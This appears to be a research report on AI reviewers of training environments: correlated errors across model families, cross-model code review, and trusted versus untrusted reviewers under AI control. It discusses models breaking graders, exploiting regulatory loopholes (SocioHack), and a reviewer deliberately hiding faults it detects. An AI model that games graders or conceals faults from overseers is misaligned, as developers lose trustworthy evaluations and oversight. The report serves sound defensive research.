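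Rajan's three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which broke 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, provide real data. Together they broke 29 tasks at least twice and 35 at least once, which implies the following breakdown:

| Runs that broke the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 14 |

If every task were equally easy to break and the runs had succeeded independently at these rates, together they would have broken about 45 tasks instead of 35. Tasks clearly differ in how easily Sonnet 5.5 can break them. Part of the gap may come from tasks with no loophole, so the gap doesn't measure only blind spots.

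An estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao allows for such differences. Suppose run after run has the same probability $p_i$ of breaking task $i$, and let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the expected numbers of tasks broken in none, one and two of three runs:

$$f_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^3,\qquad f_1=\sum_i 3p_i(1-p_i)^2,\qquad f_2=\sum_i 3p_i^2(1-p_i)$$

A standard inequality, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then gives

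$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{3f_2}$$

The observed counts give $6^2/(3 \times 8) = 1.5$. Adding the 35 tasks already broken brings the total to about 36.5. This calculation is not Rajan's. Tasks broken only once raise the estimate because they suggest that other tasks could easily have been broken but weren't. False alarms would also tend to appear only once, so the estimate may be somewhat too high if some of Rajan's exploits are harmless differences from the reference.

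The sums should include only tasks that Sonnet 5.5 has some chance of breaking. A task with a loophole that the model can never find has $p_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to $f_1$ or $f_2$ and looks the same in the data as a task with sound tests. The figure of 36.5 is therefore a rough minimum for the number of tasks that this model would break in many more runs with the same prompt. It does not measure loopholes that only another attacker could find.

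Sonnet 5.5 never got a patch past the tests on 10 of the 14 unbroken tasks, so a more capable attacker or a different review method might still find loopholes there. If either broke five of the 14, the number of broken tasks would rise to 40, well above the estimate from Sonnet's own runs.

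## Do models of the same family miss the same faults?

Models of the same family probably miss some of the same faults, but the evidence is indirect. On exam questions, models from the same company make slightly more similar mistakes than models from different companies, but most of the similarity is common to models from all companies. In code review, the reviewer's skill seems to matter more than its family. No published study appears to have measured how often a generator and a reviewer miss the same fault in a generated environment.

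### Three reasons to miss the same fault

Two models can have the same gap in their knowledge. In Python, `1` and `True` are equal, so the reference solution for `dedupe` turns `[1, True]` into `(1,)`. If both the generator and the reviewer miss this, neither will check whether the two entries should count as duplicates.

Models of the same family can also read an ambiguous instruction the same way. The `dedupe` instruction doesn't say which copy of a repeated entry to keep. Keeping the first copies turns `[3, 1, 3, 2, 1]` into 3, 1, 2, while keeping the last copies gives 3, 2, 1. If the generator assumes first copies and adds an order check that rejects 3, 2, 1, a reviewer that makes the same assumption will see nothing wrong with the check.

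Finally, a reviewer may be less critical of work that resembles its own. It might flag the tuple check in unfamiliar code but accept the same check in a program written in its own style.

Running the code on unusual inputs can expose a knowledge gap, and a clearer instruction prevents the misreading whichever model is the reviewer. Rewriting the code in another style might reduce the effect of a preference. A reviewer from another family could help with all three problems, but only if it has different gaps, readings and preferences.

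### Why only the errors count

If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each is right only half the time, they agree on 50%. Overall agreement therefore mostly reflects accuracy, and testing whether reviewers miss the same faults requires comparing their errors.

Two models can make errors on the same cases, and they can also give the same wrong answer when they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Error consistency measures whether their errors fall on the same questions. It is Cohen's kappa with each answer counted only as right or wrong, and if the models are equally accurate, it equals the correlation $r$ in the joint-miss formula.

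Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two aspects in a measure called CAPA. It uses the probability that each model gives to every answer option. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the two models' probabilities for option $o$. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions in the dataset $D$:

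$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Expected agreement depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and on the number of options $m_x$ for each question:

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{m_x-1}$$

CAPA puts these two values into the formula for Cohen's kappa. The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. Because CAPA uses probabilities, it doesn't treat a model split 51 to 49 between two options as the opposite of one split 49 to 51.

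The measures can give very different results. In the following invented examples, both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are completely confident in every answer:

| Both wrong | Both give the same wrong answer | Same answer when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.3% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 3% | 75% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 12% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.19 |
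| 12% | 9% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Of the three measures, error consistency is the closest to what a developer needs for reviewers. A reviewer either finds a fault or misses it, so only one wrong answer is possible. The second and fourth rows score the same on Kim and colleagues' measure, although the models fail together three times as often in the fourth. Giving the same wrong answer is still useful evidence that models share a misconception or misreading.

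Models can also make the same errors because some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for human programmers. So if two models from the same family share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, that doesn't show that family is the cause. A useful test compares same-family pairs with different-family pairs of similar accuracy on the same cases.

Wrong labels can also make models appear to share errors. Suppose 3% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, and two models with independent errors each know the right answer 90% of the time. On 2.4% of all questions, both models are right but the key marks both wrong. Both are actually wrong on about 1% of questions. If each knew the right answer 60% of the time, these false shared errors would fall to 1.1%, while real ones would rise to about 16%. Wrong labels therefore distort the comparison most for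 accurate models. In a test of reviewers, a supposed fault that is actually harmless has the same effect, because every good reviewer will be marked as missing it.

### Shared errors on exam questions

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. That baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

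The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the agreement is associated with a shared company, a shared base architecture and the two models' accuracy. For two models of average accuracy that share neither company nor architecture, it predicts agreement of about 40% on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm, each roughly 27 percentage points above random choice. A shared company adds 6.6 points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm. The Hugging Face data also records architecture, because its models are open, and a shared architecture adds another 7.6 points there.

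Accuracy can matter more than family. On Helm, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds 13.5 points, about six times the effect of coming from the same company. On the Hugging Face questions, it adds 5 points, slightly less than the effect of coming from the same company.

In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The differences between their ratings and human ones were also strongly correlated across models. The estimated effect of a shared company was 0.021, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

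Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer that wants an independent reviewer should therefore compare the models' errors, because the company name may be a poor guide to how a model was made.

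Goel and colleagues tested whether better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. CAPA, which measures how similar the models' errors are, rose with accuracy. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

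Part of the trend could come from wrong labels, which affect accurate models most. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions is very different from checking reward code. But the results are a reason to doubt that models will make less similar mistakes as they improve, without any effort to make them differ.

### When a judge seems to favour its own kind

Interest in this question grew out of work on models as judges. Goel et al. cite two 2024 studies, by Liu et al. and Panickssery et al., which found that models rate their own output too highly. An obvious response was to use another model as the judge, and Goel et al. tested whether that is enough.

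Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions both as multiple choice and in free text. Each model's similarity to nine judges was measured from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges then decided whether the free-text answers were right without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After controlling for the models' accuracy, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

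In one example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Shared errors can make a judge appear to favour models from its own family, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Kim and colleagues show how by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Such a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts their wrong answers when they match its own. It also underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are wrong. Some judges overrated models from their own company by an especially large amount.

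Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause. To do so, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. For now, the judging studies are better evidence of shared errors than of a preference for related models.

### Crossing writers and reviewers on code

In the most relevant experiments, models from different families write code and review one another's work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming contest problems. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests scored the returned program.

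The counts of fixed and broken drafts are the most useful part for this question:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Pass rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 82.8% |
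| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's mistakes than GPT-5.5 did, but that result alone could be explained by Claude being the better programmer. Before any review, Claude solved 91.4% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. Even after Claude reviewed them, GPT-5.5's drafts solved slightly fewer problems than Claude did alone.

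To separate family from skill, let $m_{wr}$ be the share of writer $w$'s failed drafts that reviewer $r$ leaves unfixed, with $A$ for Claude and $O$ for GPT-5.5. The average penalty for reviewing one's own work is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(m_{AA} + m_{OO}) - (m_{AO} + m_{OA})\right]$$

Each reviewer and each writer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so general differences in their ability cancel. Xiang and colleagues did not calculate the penalty, but their counts give 7.6 percentage points. But there are only ten failed Claude drafts, so the standard error is about 12 points and the true penalty could be zero or much larger than this estimate.

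Each model also broke fewer of its own correct drafts than of the other model's. This could be because each model changes its own drafts less often, which would also lead it to fix fewer of its own mistakes. This difference too could be due to chance.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how many errors different reviewers found in the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude itself. Claude reviewed the pieces both in the original conversation and in fresh sessions.

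One fresh Claude review and one review by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing families. The smaller Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. On the code modules, a fresh Claude session did better than the other developers' models, even though Claude had written the code.

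Song also measured the overlap between two reviews, which is the number of errors found in both divided by the number found in at least one. It was 52.2% for two sessions of the same model and 37 to 46% for different models. Some of that difference may come from unequal skill, because a reviewer that finds 40 errors can't have an overlap above 50% with one that finds 80.

Another Claude session transcribed the results of the Claude reviews and didn't keep the raw output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had generated the files. The planted errors aren't necessarily ones Claude would have made or missed when writing the code, so the experiment can't measure how often the generator and reviewer miss the same fault.

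A reviewer from the same model family as the writer seems to catch some kinds of bug reliably. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in Claude-written code in every run, including an error in the leap-year rule and a search that stopped at the wrong point. The study then tested four models from three families on five bugs that they could recognise only with domain knowledge that the code didn't state. Detection ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. A reviewer from a second family can therefore help if it happens to have the missing knowledge, but so can stating that knowledge in the specification.

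Reviewers also differ in strictness, which complicates the comparison. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs written by all ten. Half of the programs were wrong because the model that wrote them had relied on a false assumption, and each was paired with a correct program by the same model for the same request. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were much stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by more than 15 percentage points.

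A Claude reviewer in that experiment would miss most wrong programs, whether another Claude model or a GPT model wrote them. Two lenient reviewers would also agree on most faults because both pass almost everything. A family effect would appear only if Claude reviewers accepted more of Claude's wrong programs than expected from their general leniency. Sorting the experiment's 21,800 verdicts by author and reviewer could show whether this happens for code.

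*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats its comparisons of reviewers from the same vendor as comparisons between whole review set-ups, because the models, sampling and strictness also differ. It reports false positives alongside recall.

Chance variation can also look like a difference between model families. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) reports that when models from two families reviewed the same code change, each found problems the other missed. The paper cautions against treating this single observation as a family effect. Elsewhere in the study, two runs of the same design scored 15 and 20 out of 24.

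The same paper cites a larger experiment, with 2,880 scenarios, which suggests that the evidence reviewers read may matter more than which company made them. When different models voted after reading the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources of evidence, the figure was 22.9%. Reviewers from different families can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading instruction.

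### Evidence closer to environments

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reviewing environments. Its collection, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings, such as airline ticketing or drug patents, each with written rules and a scoring scheme. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed. Another 20 are largely model-written, and the last 20 are fictional versions of those.

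The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose plans that score highly. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but in the real-world settings its plans matched 61% of the amendments that had later closed loopholes.

When the researchers asked the same model to criticise the plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. It reliably flagged exploits that involved explicit legal or ethical terms, but tended to miss those that relied on vague procedures or on interactions between several institutions' rules. A model can therefore learn to use a loophole that it doesn't recognise when asked.

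This could be a weakness specific to Qwen, or the loopholes could be hard for any model to recognise. Liu and colleagues don't report testing another model as critic, so the 37% doesn't show which explanation is right. They did train four other models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and each rediscovered 46 to 52% of the real amendments, but those totals don't show whether the models found the same ones. The 37% also doesn't measure how often the model would flag a legitimate plan.

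The hardening experiments by Zeng and colleagues let us compare model families on actual graders. OpenAI models repaired the environments, and then one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attacked them. If models of the same family tend to find the same exploits, the OpenAI models should have closed more of the loopholes that an OpenAI attacker would use.

On Terminal-Bench, when attackers had only the task instruction, the success rate fell by 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83% for Claude Opus 5 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these figures include the effect of moving the grader to a separate workspace, which is an automatic step that doesn't depend on what the hardening model notices. Starting from the separated environments isolates the effect of the repair loop. The table shows how far the loop then reduced each attacker's success rate, in percent:

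| Tasks | What the attacker saw | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Instruction only | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| Terminal-Bench | Grader's code | 45 | 34 | 49 |
| SETA | Instruction only | 57 | 44 | 56 |
| SETA | Grader's code | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| KernelBench | Grader's code | 35 | 12 | 41 |

(On KernelBench, separation had already stopped nearly all attacks that used only the instruction, so there was little left for the loop to reduce.)

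The apparent disadvantage against Gemini in the first comparison disappears. On Terminal-Bench with only the instruction, the loop worked almost equally well against all three attackers. It reduced the OpenAI attacker's success more than Google's in two of the other four rows and less in the other two. Opus 5's success fell least in three of the five rows, perhaps because it is the strongest attacker and could find the loopholes that remained.

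These results show no clear family pattern, although they can't rule out a small one. All the hardening models came from OpenAI, so the results can't be compared with environments hardened by a Claude or Gemini model. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own attacks, which could bias the OpenAI figures. The experiment tests whether one model's repairs stop another model's attacks, which is related to but different from whether a generator and a reviewer miss the same fault.

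### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would have models from at least two families write environments from the same briefs. Reviewers from every family would then check all the environments, with the same prompt, tools and number of attempts. Including two models from each family would show whether any effect extends to other models in the writer's family. Xiang and colleagues, and Song, compared other developers' reviewers only with the model that had written the work.

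A test of whether models of the same family miss the same faults should use faults that the generators left in by themselves, not planted ones. Finding them would take attackers from several families, execution checks on both correct and incorrect solutions, and experts examining a random sample for faults that every model missed. In Rajan's audit of training attempts, Claude supplied all the labels. The test shouldn't rely on one family in this way, because work with a fault that the family can't detect would be labeled sound.

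The analysis could then use a model such as

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = d_i - s_j + \delta F_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that reviewer $j$ misses fault $i$, $d_i$ is the fault's difficulty and $s_j$ is the reviewer's skill. $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the reviewer is from the same family as the generator that left the fault in, and 0 otherwise. The family effect is $\delta$. Because every reviewer sees every fault, the analysis can separate fault difficulty from reviewer skill. Including environments without faults would give each reviewer's false-alarm rate, so a reviewer couldn't look good by flagging everything.

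With two families, the experiment would need roughly 200 natural faults from each generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the miss rate. If one environment in ten has a fault, that means about 2,000 environments per generator. Having experts check all 4,000 at 33 minutes each would take 2,200 hours, so most of the faults would have to be found by attacks and execution checks.

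Three further rounds of review could separate the causes. In the first, reviewers would receive the technical facts needed to recognise each fault, mixed with unrelated facts so that the list didn't reveal the faults. If the family effect shrank, gaps in knowledge were probably responsible. In the second, people would rewrite the ambiguous instructions to state the intended reading. In the third, a model from a different family would restyle the reward code and the reference solution without changing what they do, and researchers would run both versions to check that they behaved the same. If reviewers then found more of the faults left by their own family, but no more of those left by other families, the familiar style had made their own family's faults harder to notice.

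## Should the reviewer be a weaker trusted model, the strongest model or another developer's?

The strongest available reviewer is usually the best choice against honest mistakes, unless it misses nearly the same faults as the generator. A weaker model is mainly useful for guarding against a reviewer that notices a fault and deliberately doesn't report it. No single model is best against both problems, so a developer will probably want more than one reviewer.

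### Trusted and untrusted reviewers

AI control researchers study how developers can use AI models safely even if some of the models are deliberately working against them. These researchers call a model *trusted* if the developer is confident that it isn't doing this, and *untrusted* if the developer can't rule it out, even if the model is in fact well behaved.

According to Redwood Research's *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb…*, a model is easiest to trust when it is too weak to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). Trusted models therefore tend to be weak, and the strongest models are untrusted by default.

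A trusted reviewer is one that the developer can assume won't let faults through on purpose, though it may still miss some by mistake. An untrusted reviewer is most worrying if it is a copy of the generator, because it might pass a deliberate loophole for the same reason the generator left it. Studies of environment review have mostly measured accidental misses, so nobody knows how likely a copy is to do this.

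A reviewer should be competent and have different blind spots from the generator to catch honest mistakes, but the developer also needs to be able to trust it to catch deliberate omissions. A copy of the generator is probably the most competent reviewer of its work, but it is also the least independent. The ratings below are rough judgments because no published study appears to have compared all four choices on the same environments.

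| Reviewer | Competence | Independence | Trust | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model from the same developer | Low without extra help | Uncertain, since it may share the family's gaps | High, if it is too weak to scheme | Low per call, but it needs more attempts and checks | Environments stay in-house |
| Copy of the generator, or a stronger model from the same developer | Highest | Lowest for a copy | Low | Higher per call | Environments stay in-house |
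| Another developer's model | Varies | Probably somewhat higher | Low if the model is strong | The other developer's price | Environments leave the company, unless it can run the model itself |
| Several models, with people deciding disagreements | High | Highest | Highest, if people also check what the models passed | Highest, because of people's time | Depends on the models |

### When the weaker reviewer leaves fewer faults

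Suppose again that the generator misses 20% of possible faults. The stronger reviewer from the earlier example also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between its misses and the generator's, and leaves 12% of possible faults. For a weaker reviewer that misses 40%, with a correlation of only 0.1, the formula for joint misses gives

$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.1\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.10$$

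The weaker reviewer therefore leaves 10%, less than the stronger one, even though it misses twice as many overall. They are equal when the stronger reviewer's correlation is about 0.37. This tie point depends on the weaker reviewer's own correlation:

| Weaker reviewer's correlation | Faults it leaves | Stronger reviewer's correlation at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 0.37 |
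| 0.2 | 11.9% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 0.62 |

The weaker reviewer is the better choice only if the stronger one's correlation is higher by at least 0.25. A developer shouldn't assume such a large gap, since even models from different companies make many of the same errors.

The real difference in skill can also be larger than in this example. Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke 35 SWE-bench Verified tasks in at least one of Rajan's three runs. It missed about 20% of those tasks per run, and the older Sonnet 4 missed at least 69%. A reviewer that misses 69% leaves 13.8% of faults even if its misses are independent of the generator's, which is more than the stronger reviewer leaves with a correlation of 0.5. The comparison favours Sonnet 5.5, because it counts only tasks that Sonnet 5.5 broke at least once, but it suggests that a much older model can be too weak for independence to make up the difference.

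### Helping a weaker reviewer

A weaker reviewer can do better with more attempts and access to the grader's source code. Zeng and colleagues hardened tasks using models weaker than those that later attacked them. Across three collections, Claude Opus 5 could originally break 295 tasks when given only the instruction, and 201 of these withstood three new attempts after hardening. Hiding the source code from the attacker used during hardening reduced the cost on Terminal-Bench from $1.45 to $0.54 a task, but left the tasks much easier to break. The experiment didn't test whether the weaker models were too weak to scheme, so it doesn't show that they can be trusted.

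Execution checks can help even more. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models review software repairs by GPT-5.4. One repair was supposed to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false, but it accepted the number 1 because Python treats `1` and `True` as equal.

The reviewers first received an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and possible gaps, which nobody had checked. They then also received the results of the benchmark's official tests. The table covers 90 defective attempts and 32 correct ones:

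| Reviewer | Defects caught from the summary | Correct repairs rejected | Defects caught with test results | Correct repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
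| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Larger models weren't consistently better, but no model did much better than guessing when it saw only the summary. The share of defects a reviewer caught was at most 10 percentage points higher than the share of correct repairs it rejected. Most reviewers were nearly perfect when they also saw the test results, but the same tests determined the right answers, so the reviewers only had to read the outcome, which a script can do more reliably. Some reviewers still got it wrong. In other cases that Guo and colleagues examined, small models rejected a correct repair because they misreported the tests as failed when the evidence showed they had passed.

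A reviewer of environments can't use this shortcut, because the official tests are the grader it has to check. Guo and colleagues also tried a system that works without official tests. A model writes a new test, and the system keeps it only if it fails on the unrepaired code. The system rejects repairs that fail the new test and accepts those that pass. An 8-billion-parameter model reviews the cases that no automatic check settles.

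This system caught 76% of the defective attempts but rejected 66% of the correct ones. The small reviewer handled 85 of the 121 attempts and caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. Of the repairs that failed a new test, 82% were defective. Only 30% of those that passed were correct, which is about the same as the share among all attempts that changed any code. Passing one model-written test therefore seems to be very weak evidence that a repair is correct.

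Weak reviewers are better at recognising a fault when they are told what it is. Guo and colleagues removed part of the logic from 15 correct repairs. The 8-billion-parameter model caught 7% of the altered repairs without help and 100% when given a note describing the missing logic. A strong model could therefore look for faults and a weaker trusted model could check its claims. But every note in this test was correct, so the result doesn't show whether the weak model would reject a false claim.

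### Using another developer's model

Developers can already combine models from different companies. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions an official OpenAI plugin that lets Anthropic's Claude Code call OpenAI's Codex for a review. According to the paper, however, hiding which model wrote the code doesn't make the reviewer independent. It may reduce favouritism, but it can't remove a gap in knowledge that both models share.

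A reviewer from another developer can also add mistakes of its own. In Song's experiment, other developers' models raised 1,995 false alarms, and a keyword search linked 187 of them to gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of the 187 were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. Reviewers could make the same mistake with environments that use recent software.

The same experiment suggests that outside reviewers may be more useful for instructions than for reward code. On tutorials, all six set-ups with an outside reviewer scored higher than all four in which Claude reviewed its own work, while a fresh Claude session scored highest on code. These differences are descriptive, and each category had only ten pieces. But the pattern is plausible, because a reader with different assumptions should help most when instructions are ambiguous.

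The reviewer's skill affects whether a review by another developer's model is worth paying for. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, having Claude Opus 4.7 review GPT-5.5's programs added $0.25 to the cost of each task, or about $1.40 for each additional problem solved. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's programs added $0.16 per task and lowered the pass rate. In the examples the researchers read, the reviewer usually fixed one detail when it helped and often rewrote a working program when it did harm. They had not prompted it to decide first whether the program needed any change. A reviewer of environments could avoid some of this harm by only reporting faults and leaving repairs to a separate step with its own checks.

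Confidentiality may be the biggest obstacle to using another developer's model. A training environment shows which skills a developer is working on and how it rewards them, and it may contain the answers to its tasks. Sending thousands of environments to a competitor's service would reveal much of this. A developer can avoid the problem by running a model with public weights on its own machines, and several of the reviewers that Guo and colleagues tested have public weights. Sending only the instructions reveals less, but then the outside reviewer can't tell whether the grader matches them.

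### When a reviewer might stay silent

Testing a reviewer with planted faults can show whether it is able to find them, but not whether it would deliberately stay silent about a fault. A reviewer that recognised the test could report every planted fault and still ignore real ones, so a better score would not make the developer more confident in its honesty.

A developer can use a reviewer's reports without trusting the reviewer, because a working exploit proves that a loophole exists no matter which model wrote the exploit. Trust matters when the reviewer reports no faults. A strong untrusted model can therefore safely add to the list of faults, but its approval alone shouldn't be enough to let an environment into training.

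A stronger reviewer that misses 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.2, would leave 7.2% of possible faults, compared with 10% for the weaker reviewer in the earlier example. It would lose this advantage if it kept quiet about roughly 22% of the faults it found. This calculation counts every fault equally, but a reviewer that stayed silent on purpose might do so about the most serious ones.

### Letting people decide disagreements

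People and models may each catch faults that the other misses. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested models on bugs in proposed code changes. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those found only after merging. Overall it found 71.9%, and adding the human findings raised this to 82.1%. The reported cost of the model's review was $2.97.

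The human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs because the researchers chose equal numbers that people had caught and missed, so this rate doesn't measure the reviewers' skill. The model missed 20% of the bugs people had caught and 36% of those they had missed. With this mix of bugs, the correlation between human and model misses is about 0.17 (calculated from the paper's figures). That is well below the 0.5 assumed for the stronger reviewer in the earlier example, but nobody has measured this correlation for training environments. The models also did worse in large industrial codebases, which required more specialised knowledge.

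People can also remove false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2024 study by McAleese et al. in which people working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

To save time, people could examine only the environments on which two model reviewers disagree. Take an invented set of 1,000 environments, of which 100 are faulty. One reviewer finds half of the faulty ones and the other finds 40%, independently of each other, and each wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

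| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Only one flags it | 50 | 162 | 212 |
| Both pass it | 30 | 729 | 759 |

People would need about 117 hours to review the 212 disagreements at 33 minutes each, compared with 550 hours for the whole set. If they judged every disagreement correctly, they would find 50 more faulty environments. But more than three quarters of the disagreements would be false alarms, and Anthropic has found that people sometimes dismiss correct flags.

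No person would see the 30 faulty environments that both models passed, and there would be more if the models tended to miss the same faults. People should therefore also examine a random sample of the 759 environments that both models passed. A sample of 100 would contain about four faulty ones on average.
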